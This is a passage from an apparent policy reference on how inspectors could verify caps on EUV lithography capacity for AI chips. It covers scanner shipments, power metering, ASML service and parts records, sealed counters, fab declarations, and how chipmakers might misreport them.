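Weighting passes by scanner type is the simplest option. If a High-NA pass counted as two, replacing a double-patterned layer with one High-NA pass would save nothing, and replacing a triple-patterned layer would save one pass instead of two. Fabs would report a separate total for each scanner type, which would reveal little about their products.

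However, no single weight suits every layer. Intel has qualified certain layers of its 18A process on both low-NA and high-NA scanners, with matching yields, according to ASML's *High NA EUV reaches new readiness milestone with first high-volume Logic product* (2026). ASML quotes an Intel executive as saying that this flexibility increases the output of existing machines. If such a layer takes one pass on either scanner, a weight of two for high-NA passes would count double against the cap for the same result, and Intel would have a reason to move the work back to low-NA machines.

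There are still so few High-NA scanners that an agreement could start without a weight for them and add one before TSMC begins using them in volume. But agreeing on a weight would be harder by then, because each chipmaker would already know whether it stood to gain or lose.

Weighting wafer passes by exposed area makes no difference for a fully exposed wafer with half-size fields, because twice as many fields cover the same total area. Weighting by the number of fields would count that wafer about twice, even though the pass produced no extra chips.

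Area would matter mainly for wafers that a fab exposes only in part, as it might in a test, so measuring it would add little accuracy. It would also require a lot of disclosure. To claim the lower count, the fab would have to report how much of each wafer it exposed. If it also reported its field layouts, competitors could estimate the size of its customers' chips.

Weighting passes by product would address the largest source of growth in the example. Passes for AI processors and their memory could count in full, and passes for phones could count for less. A fab would then have to declare what each wafer was for, and its monthly totals could reveal how much a customer had ordered. Memory makers would also have to separate wafers for AI systems from those for phones and PCs. The agreement would again need to define an AI chip.

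Giving phone passes a lower weight can also increase total EUV output. If a phone pass counted as half an AI pass, a chipmaker could give up two million AI passes and run four million phone passes instead. That may be acceptable under an AI agreement, but it would increase the number of scanners that a party could switch to AI chips if the agreement collapsed.

Separate allowances avoid this exchange between products. In the example, they would hold AI at 60 million passes and everything else at 40 million. Better yields and High-NA scanners would still raise AI capacity from 30 gigawatts to 34, an increase of 14% instead of 64%. Counting each High-NA pass as two would reduce the increase to 8%.

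Neither change would limit how much compute a chip designer can get from a die. If the next generation of chips did twice as much work per gigawatt and used no more silicon, AI compute would still double, and only a limit on chip performance would prevent it.

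## What shipments, electricity use and service records show outsiders

Scanners are the easiest of the four units to count, and outsiders can do much of it without entering a fab. They know far less about how fast each scanner now runs, how many hours it works and how many wafers it exposes. Electricity meters, worn parts and ASML's service records could fill in some of this, but all of them require more cooperation than public documents do. (Calculations in this section are this reference's own unless the text credits them to a source.)

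The table lists the evidence roughly in order of the access it requires.

| Evidence | Who must cooperate | Scanner count | Rated capacity | Exposure hours | Wafer passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales reports, export licences, freight records | ASML, governments, freight companies | Close | Rough | None | Loose upper limit |
| Electricity use of a whole fab | Power company or chipmaker | Weak | None | Weak | None |
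| Electricity use of each scanner | Chipmaker | Only metered scanners | None | Fair, if calibrated | Rough |
| Worn parts | ASML, probably the chipmaker | Weak | None | Fair for a large fleet | Rough |
| ASML's service records | ASML, probably the chipmaker | Close | Close | Possibly close | Possibly close |
| Sealed counters | Chipmaker | Only sealed scanners | None | Close | Close |

### Sales, licences and freight

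ASML recognized sales of 53 EUV scanners in 2023, all low-NA, and 44 in 2024, of which 42 were low-NA. Adding the low-NA machines from those two years and the 44 from 2025 to the 181 that ASML had shipped by the end of 2022 gives a total of 320. Patel estimated 250 to 300 for early 2026. Part of the gap may be double counting, since a scanner shipped in late 2022 could also be counted in 2023 sales. The gap would be too large for enforcing a cap, but ASML could resolve it with a list of serial numbers.

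Revenue figures can also lag behind deliveries. ASML had recognized revenue from six High-NA scanners by the end of 2025. Tom's Hardware's *ASML projects USD71 billion in revenue by 2030* reports ten: one at Intel, one at SK hynix's M16 fab in South Korea and eight others. The extra four may have arrived after that, or ASML may not yet have booked their sale.

Outsiders can use ASML's sales totals to estimate how many EUV scanners it sold, but not which fabs received them. For the first quarter of 2026, heise online reports sales of 67 new and 12 refurbished systems of all types for €6.3 billion, with South Korea as the largest market. EUV accounted for two-thirds of that revenue, or about €4.2 billion. Tom's Hardware's *ASML looks to increase prices of its Low-NA EUV tools* gives a starting price of €170 million for the more advanced low-NA models. At that price, the quarter's EUV revenue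 equals about 25 scanners, or fewer if some were High-NA.

Export licences are better evidence of where scanners go, but a licence only permits a shipment, so inspectors would also need proof of delivery. A scanner that ASML delivers to a fab inside the EU might not need a licence.

ASML's main logistics suppliers keep their own records of each shipment's route and type of transport, which they use to calculate the emissions they report for ASML's carbon accounts (ASML, 2025). Inspectors could compare these records with ASML's delivery list. Watching cargo flights would be less reliable, because ASML is sending more of its deliveries by sea.

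Outsiders can also check scanner counts through ASML's suppliers. ASML buys about 80% of its materials and parts from other companies, and it developed the mirrors for its EUV scanners with the German optics maker ZEISS. The number of mirror sets ZEISS delivers therefore limits how many scanners ASML can have built. This check is not fully independent, because ASML owns part of the ZEISS business.

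The scanners are also concentrated in a few places. According to eeNews Europe's *Power is next challenge for EUV lithography*, the research firm TechInsights tracks 31 fabs that use EUV and another 28 that will by the end of 2030. If 320 scanners are spread across 31 fabs, the average fab has about ten. Inspectors could visit every site. New fab construction gives them early notice of where scanners may go next, but not of how many.

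Some scanners will move after delivery. Many of ASML's customers sell machines they no longer need, and ASML runs a relocation service that can also upgrade a machine during the move. A register of scanners would need a new entry for each change of owner, site or configuration.

Public evidence about rated capacity is weaker because it rarely identifies which machines ASML has upgraded, and the upgrade business is still growing. In the *Q3 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026), Dassen forecasts that installed-base revenue will rise from €3.3 billion in the third quarter to €3.7 billion in the fourth, largely because of upgrades.

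Shipment records give only an upper limit on wafer passes. If all 320 low-NA scanners ran nonstop at 230 wafers per hour, they would make about 645 million passes a year. At the 2022 average of 925 passes a day each, they would make 108 million. Shipment records alone could not show whether the fleet complied with a pass cap set between those figures.

### What an electricity meter measures

Electricity use looks like a promising way to monitor EUV scanners because they draw so much power. TechInsights' *EUV Lithography* puts a scanner's use at up to 10.2 gigawatt-hours (GWh) a year, an average of about 1.2 megawatts. *Shining brighter* (van Gerven, 2025) gives up to 12.2 GWh a year for High-NA scanners. eeNews Europe reports a maximum draw of 1.4 megawatts, and a machine running at that level all year would use almost exactly that much. These figures are better read as maximums than as typical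 consumption.

ASML's annual report lists each model's power and throughput under test conditions. The last column of the table converts these figures into passes per gigawatt-hour.

| Model and year of test | Power, megawatts | Wafers per hour | Kilowatt-hours per pass | Passes per GWh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NXE:3400B, 2018 | 1.44 | 112 | 12.8 | 78,000 |
| NXE:3400C, 2020 | 1.31 | 136 | 9.6 | 104,000 |
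| NXE:3600D, 2023 | 1.23 | 160 | 7.7 | 130,000 |
| NXE:3800E, 2025 | 1.26 | 230 | 5.5 | 182,000 |
| EXE:5000A (High-NA), 2025 | 1.37 | 53 | 25.8 | 39,000 |

From 2018 to 2025, the power draw of a new low-NA scanner fell by 13% while its throughput doubled. One gigawatt-hour runs any of the low-NA models for roughly 700 to 800 hours but covers between 78,000 and 182,000 passes, depending on the model, so electricity use is a much better guide to hours than to passes. The High-NA result is even harder to compare, because the test used a dose of 50 mJ/cm² instead of 30 and the machine could not yet run at its full 110 wafers per hour.

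The conversion from electricity use to wafer passes also depends on what the fab prints. At Patel's production rate of 75 wafers per hour, an NXE:3800E drawing 1.26 megawatts would use 16.8 kilowatt-hours per pass. An inspector who divided the scanner's electricity use by ASML's figure of 5.5 kilowatt-hours per pass would estimate about three times as many passes as the fab had made.

ASML's energy figures follow an industry test standard that converts cooling and gas flows into equivalent kilowatt-hours and adds them to electricity use, so a meter on the scanner's own power supply would give a lower reading.

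Efficiency measures will keep changing the relationship between a scanner's electricity use and its output. TSMC has cut the power consumption of its scanners by 24%, according to Shilov, so a scanner could run 32% longer on the same electricity. ASML is introducing equipment that recovers 80% of the hydrogen that protects a scanner's optics. Hydrogen handling takes more than 20% of the machine's energy, and ASML expects to save half of the power used for the recovered hydrogen. Inspectors who tracked hydrogen purchases instead of electricity would see an even larger drop, with no change in output.

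A meter for the whole fab is much less useful. EUV accounts for about 11% of a fab's electricity, according to TechInsights. If a fab has 20 scanners that each use 10.2 GWh a year, the whole site uses about 1,850 GWh. A hidden 21st scanner would add about 0.6%, plus whatever the machines around it used. Normal changes in production or air conditioning could easily hide that increase.

Published energy totals can instead lead outsiders to count too few scanners. TSMC (2025) describes a power-saving programme that should cut each EUV scanner's yearly consumption by 8% and save 190 GWh in total by 2030. If a scanner uses 10.2 GWh a year, the TechInsights maximum, 8% is about 0.8 GWh, and saving 190 GWh over five years would take 47 scanners. That is well under half of TSMC's fleet, which Tom's Hardware had put at 130 in mid-2024. Perhaps the scanners use much less than the maximum, or TSMC's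 total leaves out some of them.

### How much an idle scanner draws

ASML measures scanners in full production, idle and asleep, but its table gives a single power figure for each test. The best public clue to how much power use differs between these states is the power-saving mode, which briefly turns off the tin-vaporizing laser when the scanner needs no EUV light. ASML puts the immediate saving at about 400 kilowatts, which would leave an NXE:3800E drawing roughly 860 kilowatts, or two-thirds of its normal power. TSMC reports a 44% reduction from its own programme, which would leave about 710 kilowatts.

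A scanner in the new sleep mode therefore probably draws between 0.7 and 0.9 megawatts. Without that mode, the laser stays on when the scanner is idle, so an idle scanner may draw almost as much power as a busy one.

For a scanner that is always either running or asleep, an inspector could calculate its running time like this:

running hours = (annual energy − sleep power × 8,760) / (running power − sleep power)

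A scanner that draws 1.26 megawatts while running and 0.86 in sleep mode uses 10.0 GWh a year if it runs 70% of the time and 10.5 GWh if it runs 85% of the time. That increase in running time raises its exposure hours by 21% but its electricity use by only 5%, or 8% at TSMC's lower sleep power. A small error in either power figure would therefore produce a large error in the estimated hours. If the scanner has no sleep mode, the two power figures are nearly equal and the formula can't give a useful estimate.

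Separate meters and a calibration test for each scanner would reduce the error. Inspectors would have to repeat the test after upgrades and distinguish sleep from repairs, when the power draw could be different again. They should also check that sleep mode was on when they set the baseline. Otherwise, an operator could leave it off during the baseline year, record high consumption, and later turn it on and run the scanner for more hours without using more electricity.

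Outsiders can also use TSMC's figures to estimate how often its scanners wait. If the programme cuts power by 44% while active and by 8% over the year, it must be active about 18% of the time. TSMC based the 8% on a pilot in one fab, so other sites may differ. It planned to extend the programme to all its EUV scanners by the end of 2025, which should make their electricity use a better guide to running time.

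Power data would be most useful to confirm that a scanner is switched off. Scher and colleagues would require operators to power off AI chips whose use inspectors could not verify, with continuous checks that they stayed off. The same rule could apply to surplus scanners under a pass cap. Inspectors could tell a reading near zero from 0.7 megawatts without knowing the scanner's dose or throughput.

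### What ASML's engineers can see

ASML has around 10,000 customer-support employees, who work on its machines day and night. One of them, Edison Alameda, is an EUV support engineer in Arizona whom the company profiles. He starts his day with a report on customers' problems over the previous 12 hours and how colleagues responded. When a scanner breaks down, he reviews its data remotely while other engineers work at the machine. He also uses dashboards and predictive software to monitor equipment continuously and plan maintenance.

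ASML should therefore have detailed records of downtime. It also has other records that bear on a cap:

- **Configuration.** ASML sells the upgrades and tests new machines before delivery. Slides from ASML (2023) plot factory test results for individual NXE:3600Ds. Test records and upgrade invoices together could give the current rating of each scanner.
- **Output.** ASML runs software that looks for lost productivity in customers' fabs, and it compares performance across sites. It has also published the number of scanners that exposed more than half a million wafers in a year, so it must have had annual counts for individual machines.
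- **Light-source performance.** ASML reviewed how its sources were performing at customers' sites in *High-power EUV light sources (>500w) for high throughput* (2024). A pulse count would also help it plan collector replacements.
- **Parts.** ASML fills more than 99% of parts requests within 24 hours from stocks near its customers, so it has to know what each site orders.

ASML's lithography systems produce data from more than 100,000 sensors and actuators, but the company may not receive all of it. To estimate the lifetime emissions of its products, ASML takes the usual shares of production and idle time from customer surveys, and its engineers check the figures every two years. It would have little need for surveys if it had complete logs for every scanner and could use them freely. Some customers may not share their logs, or may allow ASML to use them only for repairs, so ASML may be unable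 to give negotiators a full history of exposure hours on request.

### Who controls the data

ASML's descriptions of customer support don't specify who owns this data, but they make clear that customers control access to the machines. Alameda has to justify requests for extra time on a scanner, and he describes treating customers' information as sensitive. A chipmaker could therefore delay an inspection that relied on ASML staff, even if ASML were willing. Whether the chipmaker could also cut off remote data depends on the service contract.

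The contract would also show whether ASML charges for service by output. ASML's net service and field-option sales rose 15.6% in 2024, to €6.5 billion, which it said was partly because certain customers used their machines more. A fee for each wafer could explain that, but so could an ordinary contract, because busier machines need more parts and repairs.

If some fees depend on the number of wafers processed, the invoices would be excellent evidence of compliance with a cap on wafer passes. ASML would gain from a high count and the customer from a low one, so each would have a reason to catch the other's errors. Records of fixed fees would show only that the customer had paid for service. Negotiators could find out early which kind of fee applies by asking for the payment terms, without seeing any production data.

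Purchase invoices may also help establish rated capacity. Tom's Hardware reports that ASML bases its prices partly on output, so a customer would normally know what throughput it was paying for.

Governments could require access to service data as a condition of new export licences, but such a rule would not cover almost all of the existing fleet. If it took effect at the start of 2027 and ASML delivered 85 low-NA scanners that year, it would cover only about 18% of low-NA scanners by the end of the year. To include older scanners, governments could apply the same condition to upgrades, spare parts and service visits. A chipmaker that refused access would have to keep its scanners running without ASML's help.

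### Parts as a check on hours

A scanner wears out parts as it runs, so replacement records provide a check on its reported hours. For example, at the wear and pulse rates in Hosler's model, a fab that replaced a scanner's collector after it lost 30% of its reflectivity (a threshold chosen for illustration) would do so about every 107 days.

For a single scanner, one collector more or less would change the estimate by about 30%. In a fleet of 100 scanners, a 10% increase in use would require 34 extra collectors a year, which inspectors would be more likely to notice.

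Collector wear depends on the amount of light, not the number of passes, so doubling the dose doubles the wear per wafer. The 1,000-watt source would also deliver two-thirds more pulses per hour of light. Inspectors would need to know the source model and typical dose to convert a count of collectors into exposure hours or wafer passes.

Better parts would weaken the check further. Shilov reports that TSMC's in-house pellicles achieve 4.5 times the output of commercial ones. If that means 4.5 times as many wafers per pellicle, TSMC would need 78% fewer pellicles for the same production. ASML's parts records wouldn't include the in-house pellicles.

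Parts have a practical advantage over software records because inspectors can physically examine them. ASML reuses 90% of the parts that come back from customers and its own factories, so many worn parts pass through its repair system. Inspectors could measure the wear on a sample of these parts and compare it with the pulses reported for the scanner each part came from. They would have to visit several repair sites, because ASML is doing more of its repairs near customers.

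Scher and Thiergart propose that companies document each transfer and storage of components in the AI chip supply chain. Extending this to spare parts would make it harder for a chipmaker to use an undeclared stockpile. It would also help detect hidden scanners, since regular orders of collectors for a site with no registered scanners would need an explanation.

### Secrecy and ASML's interests

Chipmakers would object to sharing pass counts because these reveal how busy a fab is and how quickly it is expanding a new process. Reporting in bands could protect some of this information. Suppose ASML reported the annual passes of each of 300 scanners as a band 100,000 passes wide, and the fleet made 150 million passes a year. If inspectors used the midpoint of each band, their total would be off by at most 15 million, or 10%. If the scanners were spread evenly within their bands, the errors would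 mostly cancel and the total would usually be within about 1%.

A chipmaker could exploit the bands by running every scanner near the top of its band. Inspectors could prevent this by assuming each one runs at the top, although that would penalize honest operators. Alternatively, ASML could give an auditor the exact counts in confidence and publish only national totals.

ASML would have a financial interest in which metric is chosen. It expects sales of €44–45 billion in 2026, of which about €12.3 billion, more than a quarter, would be installed-base revenue, based on its actual and forecast quarterly figures. A cap on scanner count would limit new sales but make upgrades more valuable, while a cap on wafer passes would reduce demand for both. ASML could favour a metric that protected its upgrade business, and it would have little reason to report a customer that bought more upgrades than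 the rules allowed.

That is a good reason not to let ASML choose the unit or act as the only auditor. Its records could still be useful, because a false entry would have to agree with several others. To hide an upgrade, for example, ASML might have to alter its records of the invoice, the software, the parts delivery and the engineer's visit. Inspectors could compare these with freight and supplier records, which ASML doesn't control.

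ASML's service records would cover EUV fabs in Taiwan, South Korea, the United States and other countries, but none in China. Under an agreement between the United States and China, the Chinese government would therefore have to trust figures from a Dutch company subject to export controls set by China's rivals. It would probably want its own inspectors to see the original records or take independent measurements.

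Chipmakers that do their own maintenance would leave fewer records with ASML. The company trains customers' engineers at centres in the Netherlands and Taiwan, and offers them manuals and software through an online portal. It resolves about 95% of problems locally, so its headquarters may not hold the full history of every repair. An agreement could require fabs to report their own maintenance, and inspectors could compare those reports with parts orders. The comparison would work less well if a chipmaker learned to make or repair the parts itself.

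### Sealed counters

Inspectors could avoid much of this dependence by attaching their own counters to the scanners. Scher and colleagues cite as a precedent the International Atomic Energy Agency, which increasingly supplements inspections with round-the-clock surveillance equipment. On an EUV scanner, a sealed unit could record the total number of wafers exposed, hours spent processing them and pulses of light. It would not need to record the mask pattern, the customer's name or the settings for each layer.

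The unit would keep its running totals in tamper-evident housing and sign each reading cryptographically, so that inspectors could detect later changes. Inspectors would read the unit during visits or receive the totals at fixed intervals. Monthly totals would reveal less about production than a live feed, but they would delay the discovery of a violation.

Collecting all three totals would make false readings harder to keep up. Suppose a fab's usual work needs 32 seconds of light per wafer from a source that fires 60,000 times a second, or 1.92 million pulses per pass. A scanner with 400,000 recorded passes should then show about 770 billion pulses. If the pulse counter shows 1,150 billion, either a third of the real passes are missing from the record or the average dose has risen by half. Inspectors could check the pulse count against power data and collector wear, then ask the fab to document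 any increase in dose.

The wafer sensor would be the hardest part to design. A counter that copied its number from the scanner's software would also copy any false number, so the sensor would have to be separate. It would have to detect each wafer on the exposure stage without contaminating the vacuum or disturbing the machine's alignment, and distinguish a complete pass from a test or an interrupted exposure. ASML would need to help design and install the device, so the parties would want other experts to examine it before they trusted it.

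Retrofitting the fleet would require downtime, which ASML says can cost customers thousands of euros per minute. Installing the counters during planned maintenance would reduce this cost. If the agreement limited only exposure hours, a simpler counter might be enough, since a sensor for EUV light or laser activity could detect use without tracking individual wafers.

Inspectors could fit sealed counters only to scanners they knew about. They could use ASML's records to detect a diverted ASML machine, but not one that another manufacturer had built. If another company started selling EUV scanners, an agreement would need the same delivery, upgrade and parts records from it. A secret programme would supply no records, so inspectors would have to look for its components, its specialist staff, or a fab with the power and equipment for EUV but no declared scanners.

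## Fab declarations and how chipmakers could game them

Until inspectors have sealed counters on every scanner, an agreement would have to rely partly on figures that chipmakers declare themselves. Fabs already record most of the necessary data. But they collect it to manage production, and each fab defines its terms to suit its own needs. (Calculations in this section are this reference's own unless the text credits them to a source.)

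### What a fab already records

Wafers move through a fab in lots of up to 25. A manufacturing execution system, the software that runs the production line, stores the full list of steps for each lot and sends the lot to its next machine. According to *Semiconductor Fabs III*, an account by a fab engineer, each lot's record shows which machine processed it, when processing started and stopped, and whether anything unusual happened. The machines also report temperatures, pressures and other readings. The engineer calculates that a fab with 1,000 machines, each sending 250 signals, would produce about 1,000 terabytes of data a year. The engineer doesn't work in an advanced fab, and newer machines can send readings far more often than that estimate assumes.

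Much of this data follows standards from SEMI, the chip equipment industry's trade association. Its E10 standard, first published in 1986, divides all of a machine's time into six states that cannot overlap. FabTime (2009), a newsletter from a maker of fab software, explains them in plain terms. The last column of the table adds what each state would mean for a scanner.

| E10 state | What it covers | Would the scanner expose wafers? |
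|---|---|---|
| Productive | Processing wafers, including rework and engineering runs combined with production | Yes |
| Standby | Ready to run but without wafers, an operator or other support | No |
| Engineering | Experiments, equipment evaluation and software qualification | Often |
| Scheduled downtime | Planned maintenance, setup and changes of consumables | Perhaps, in tests |
| Unscheduled downtime | Repairs, waiting for repairs and checks afterwards | Perhaps, in tests |
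| Nonscheduled | Factory shutdowns and shifts without staff | No |

Pomorski, in *Major Revision Update for SEMI E10 Specification for Definition and Measurement*, explains that a fab may create its own sub-states as long as each belongs to one of the six E10 states. He adds that chipmakers and equipment suppliers use E10 when they negotiate purchases and service contracts, so both sides already know its terms.

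Machines can report changes of state automatically. *E116 Process State Model* describes how Critical Manufacturing's fab software handles these reports. The software puts a machine in the productive state when it reports that it is busy, in standby when it is idle, and in unscheduled downtime when it is blocked. Another SEMI standard, E58, lets the machine itself keep this history, which would give inspectors a second copy to compare with the fab's.

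SEMI's E90 standard requires a machine to provide information about every wafer inside it, while the factory's own system manages the records. Kontron AIS's *SEMI E90* explains that this information includes each wafer's path through the machine and how far its processing has got. A count of wafer passes could come directly from this data, but the chipmaker controls the system that stores it.

SEMI's productivity standard, E79, defines a score called overall equipment efficiency, which falls with downtime, engineering work and rework. The score can help inspectors understand why one scanner produces less than another, but it can't replace a count, because a wafer the fab has to reprint uses the scanner as much as a good one.

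E10 has begun to cover the work a machine does as well as its time. Sun, in *Standard for Definition and Measurement of Equipment Reliability, Availability, and Maintainability (RAM)*, reports that the 2021 revision added measures such as pulse counts for the excimer lasers in exposure equipment. DUV scanners use those lasers, but EUV sources also fire in pulses, so pulse counts would suit them too.

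Masks and resist provide two more records. A scanner needs the right mask for every layer, so the fab has to track which masks it loads and for which lots. Each pass needs a fresh coat of resist, which the fab usually buys from outside. TSMC lists five main suppliers of lithographic materials and regularly reviews their deliveries. Inspectors could compare those suppliers' sales with the number of passes, but would have to allow for waste, stockpiles and changes in resist use per wafer.

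### What each declaration would contain

| Metric | What the fab declares | What the agreement must define |
|---|---|---|
| Scanner count | Serial number, model, owner, location and status of every scanner, with the serial numbers of its main modules | When a scanner enters or leaves the count, and how to treat spares and research machines |
| Rated capacity | The same register, plus each scanner's rating, hardware and software versions, and date of last upgrade | Dose, field layout, state of the collector and deadline for reporting upgrades |
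| Wafer passes | Opening and closing totals for each scanner, with production, rework, test and engineering passes listed separately | How to count partial wafers, double patterning and stitched fields |
| Exposure hours | Hours in each E10 state, plus total time spent processing wafers | When the clock starts and stops, and whether experiments count |

The definitions matter because fabs don't agree on them now. INFICON's *FabTime Newsletter* (2025) asked chipmakers how they count "moves", the steps that wafers complete. One company counted every step completed on a machine, another counted a whole group of steps as one move, and a third site counted everything except rework. If an agreement required only a fab's usual figures, two fabs could do identical work and truthfully declare different totals.

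A cap on wafer passes should count every exposure, whatever its purpose. INFICON proposes a common unit, the "value-added complete", which leaves out rework so that fabs seeking a high count have no reason to do more of it. Under a cap, fabs would want a low count, so leaving out rework would encourage them to label ordinary passes as rework.

Percentages can be misleading too. Robinson's *What Do We Mean When We Refer to Tool Availability?* gives four ways to calculate availability, depending on whether engineering time counts as available and whether nonscheduled time is counted. For an invented 168-hour week with 100 productive hours, 20 on standby, 16 of engineering, 20 of downtime and 12 nonscheduled, the four formulas give results from 71% to 87%. A declaration in hours avoids this problem, but it must still specify whether working hours include engineering time, which would raise them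 from 100 to 116.

An agreement could limit one quantity but still require fabs to declare all four: scanner count, rated throughput, wafer passes and exposure hours. Inspectors could then check the figures against each other. Chipmakers also use more than one metric to run their fabs, and Robinson's *Ten Metrics for Fab Health* recommends a daily scorecard of ten.

### Checking a fab with 50,000 wafer starts

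Suppose a fab declares 50,000 wafer starts a month on a process with 20 EUV layers, each printed in one pass. Its scanners must complete 1 million passes a month. At 75 wafers per hour and 90% running time, a scanner makes about 49,000 passes in an average month of 730 hours, so the fab needs about 20 scanners.

If inspectors count 30 scanners, the fab could be making up to 1.48 million passes. The spare capacity of 478,000 passes is enough for about 24,000 undeclared wafers a month on the same process, or about 96,000 memory wafers with five EUV layers each.

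The extra scanners don't prove that the fab is cheating. The fab may lack orders to keep them busy, or may have bought them for a new production line. The whole fleet may also be slower than the inspectors assumed. At 50 wafers per hour, the fab would need all 30 scanners for its declared production. It would need 29 if each scanner matched the average working scanner of 2022, which made about 34,000 passes a month.

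Inspectors could check the speed by timing a sample of wafers and comparing the times with those in the lot records. If the scanners do run at 75 wafers per hour, other records should show whether the spare capacity is idle or in use.

| Monthly record | If the spare capacity is idle | If it prints undeclared wafers |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent processing wafers | 13,300 | 19,700 |
| Blank wafers entering production | 50,000 | 74,000 |
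| Coats of EUV resist | 1.0 million | 1.48 million |
| Pulses of EUV light | 1.9 trillion | 2.8 trillion |
| DUV passes | 2.5 million | 3.7 million |
| Electricity for the EUV scanners | 24.2 GWh | 26.7 GWh |

The pulse figures assume 32 seconds of light per wafer at 60,000 pulses a second. The electricity figures assume that an NXE:3800E draws 1.26 megawatts when running and 0.86 in sleep mode. The DUV figures assume 50 DUV layers per wafer, as in Patel's estimate for 3 nanometres, and one pass per layer.

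Electricity is the weakest of these checks because it rises by only 11%, while most of the others rise by 48%. The DUV record is especially useful because, to hide 24,000 wafers, the fab would have to conceal about 1.2 million DUV passes as well as the EUV ones, along with all the coating, etching and measuring between them. Many of those steps take place on machines that ASML didn't make, so even a chipmaker with ASML's help would still have other records to falsify.

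If the fab says it doesn't need ten of the scanners, it could switch them off and let inspectors seal them, which would be much easier to verify than a claim that running scanners had printed only declared wafers.

An auditor could check a contract manufacturer's declaration against its customers' records. TSMC gives customers 24-hour online access to information about how their wafers are being made, and in 2025 it made 12,682 products for 534 customers. The auditor could ask the largest AI chip designers how many wafers they had received, without showing them TSMC's declaration, and compare their answers with it. This wouldn't work for a company that makes chips for itself, or if a customer had agreed to hide an order.

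### Lawful adaptation and false reporting

Chipmakers would respond to any cap by getting more from what it allows, and most of the ways to do this are legal. In a discussion of what fabs do when capacity is short, described in FabTime (2021), Jose Garcia of the chipmaker Maxim Integrated said that engineers find better ways to work, such as running fewer qualification tests. If tests make up 10% of a fab's passes and the fab halves them, it could print 5.6% more product under the same pass cap, and its declaration would be accurate.

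Inspectors should treat lawful adaptation to the cap differently from a false declaration, which breaks the agreement even if the amount misstated is small. If too much lawful adaptation weakens the cap, the parties can tighten it or change the definition. The two also differ in who has to take part.

| Metric | Example of lawful adaptation | Example of false reporting | Would the fraud need ASML's help? |
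|---|---|---|---|
| Scanner count | Replacing old scanners with faster ones | Running two scanners under one identity | Almost certainly, to build and calibrate the extra scanner |
| Rated capacity | Using a more sensitive resist | Hiding an upgrade | Usually, unless the chipmaker can make the change itself |
| Wafer passes | Running fewer tests | Deleting passes from the log | No, unless ASML keeps its own count |
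| Exposure hours | Making each hour more productive | Recording production as maintenance | No, unless ASML supposedly did the maintenance |

A chipmaker could falsify wafer passes or exposure hours using only its own staff, while most frauds involving equipment would need a second company's help. Independent records are therefore most valuable for passes and hours. ASML's service data could be one such record if ASML receives enough of it.

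### Extra machines under a scanner count

A scanner consists of large modules, and its owner may replace many of them over the years. If the register identifies a scanner only by the serial number on its frame, a chipmaker could put that number on a newly built machine and keep the old one running. That would be fraud, because two scanners would be operating under one number. Rebuilding a scanner under its old number is otherwise harmless, since a count cap would usually allow a replacement anyway.

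The remedy is to register the main modules and identify each scanner by its projection optics. No scanner can print without them, and ZEISS could confirm the serial number of each set. When a chipmaker retired a scanner, inspectors would seal the optics or watch the owner destroy them. Maintenance records would help trace other parts. A sample repair note in *Semiconductor Fabs III* lists the serial numbers of the new parts.

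Spare modules are a harder problem because every fab needs some. The same engineer suggests keeping at least one spare, and preferably two, of a part that fails once a month across a group of 12 machines, since downtime often costs more than the part. A couple of spare modules for 12 scanners would therefore look normal, but a chipmaker that collected one of every module would have the parts for a 13th scanner.

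An agreement could let fabs stock ordinary spares freely but require them to return a damaged set of projection optics to ASML before receiving a new one. A chipmaker would then need undeclared optics, and people able to align them, to assemble another scanner.

Research exemptions would create a simpler loophole. If the fab with 30 scanners could exempt three of them as research machines, those three could print about 7,400 production wafers a month. The line between research and production is often unclear even when the chipmaker is honest. *Semiconductor Fabs III* describes how engineers may divide a wafer lot for an experiment, process the parts differently and then recombine them. A wafer from an experiment can therefore continue down the production line.

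Counting research scanners like any others would remove the loophole. If the parties want to protect research, they could allow a fixed number of extra scanners for it and require the fab to destroy the wafers from those machines or keep them on site. Inspectors would then have to track wafers as well as count scanners, which would make the metric less simple.

### Low ratings under a rated-capacity cap

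Under a rated-capacity cap, a chipmaker would want its scanners to run faster than their official ratings. It could take delivery of a scanner in a slow configuration, register it at that speed and upgrade it later. If it registered its NXE:3800Es at their original 195 wafers per hour and later upgraded them to 230, their real capacity would be 18% above the registered figure.

Upgrading a scanner is lawful if the chipmaker reports the upgrade and stays under the cap. To prevent delays, the agreement could require a new rating before an upgraded scanner returned to production. A stricter rule would register the highest speed the installed hardware can reach, even if the current software doesn't allow it. A chipmaker would then gain nothing by leaving a fast scanner locked, and it would have no hidden speed to unlock if the agreement collapsed.

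A chipmaker could also lower a scanner's rating by testing it at a higher dose. Testing an NXE:3400C at 60 mJ/cm² instead of 30 would cut its rating from 135 wafers per hour to about 83. A cap of 13,500 wafers per hour would then allow 162 of these scanners instead of 100. A fixed test dose prevents this.

A dirty collector could produce a smaller error even at the correct dose. If it reflected 20% less light than a clean one, the NXE:3400C's exposure time would rise from 16.5 to 20.6 seconds per wafer, and its measured speed would fall to 117 wafers per hour, 13% below its rating. Inspectors should test with a clean collector, or measure the light at the wafer and correct the result.

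In an ordinary sale, the buyer wants proof that a scanner is as fast as ASML promised. Under a rated-capacity cap, both companies could gain from a rating that was too low, because the buyer could then buy more scanners from ASML within the same limit. Inspectors should run the test themselves or choose someone with no interest in the result. They could also compare the rating with the purchase contract and the processing times in the production logs. If a scanner regularly exposes wafers faster than its rating, inspectors should find out why, though the reason may be a low production dose.

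A chipmaker might try to increase a scanner's speed without ASML's help, for example by changing the software. Chinese engineers have reportedly worked on tools to unlock DUV machines, so inspectors can't assume that every upgrade will appear on an ASML invoice. Periodic speed tests would catch an unofficial change unless the operator reversed it first, which would be harder if the tests were unannounced.

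### Missing exposures under a pass cap

Fab software often labels wafers by purpose. FabTime's system can separate moves by lot type (production, engineering or test) and flag rework. Most rework involves lithography. When part of a lot fails inspection, the fab usually separates the affected wafers and sends them back through the same steps, so those wafers get another pass for the same layer.

If the cap exempted rework, a chipmaker could hide production by labeling it as rework. In an example from FabTime, a machine spends two of its 12 processing hours on rework. A scanner with the same proportion of rework could leave a sixth of its work out of the total. Counting every pass removes the incentive to mislabel, but it penalizes a fab that makes more mistakes.

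Some agreements might still allow extra passes for rework, perhaps to help a new fab. Inspectors could then ask for the failed measurement behind each repeat exposure and the record of the original lot. A wafer declared as rework but with no earlier exposure for the same layer would be ordinary production.

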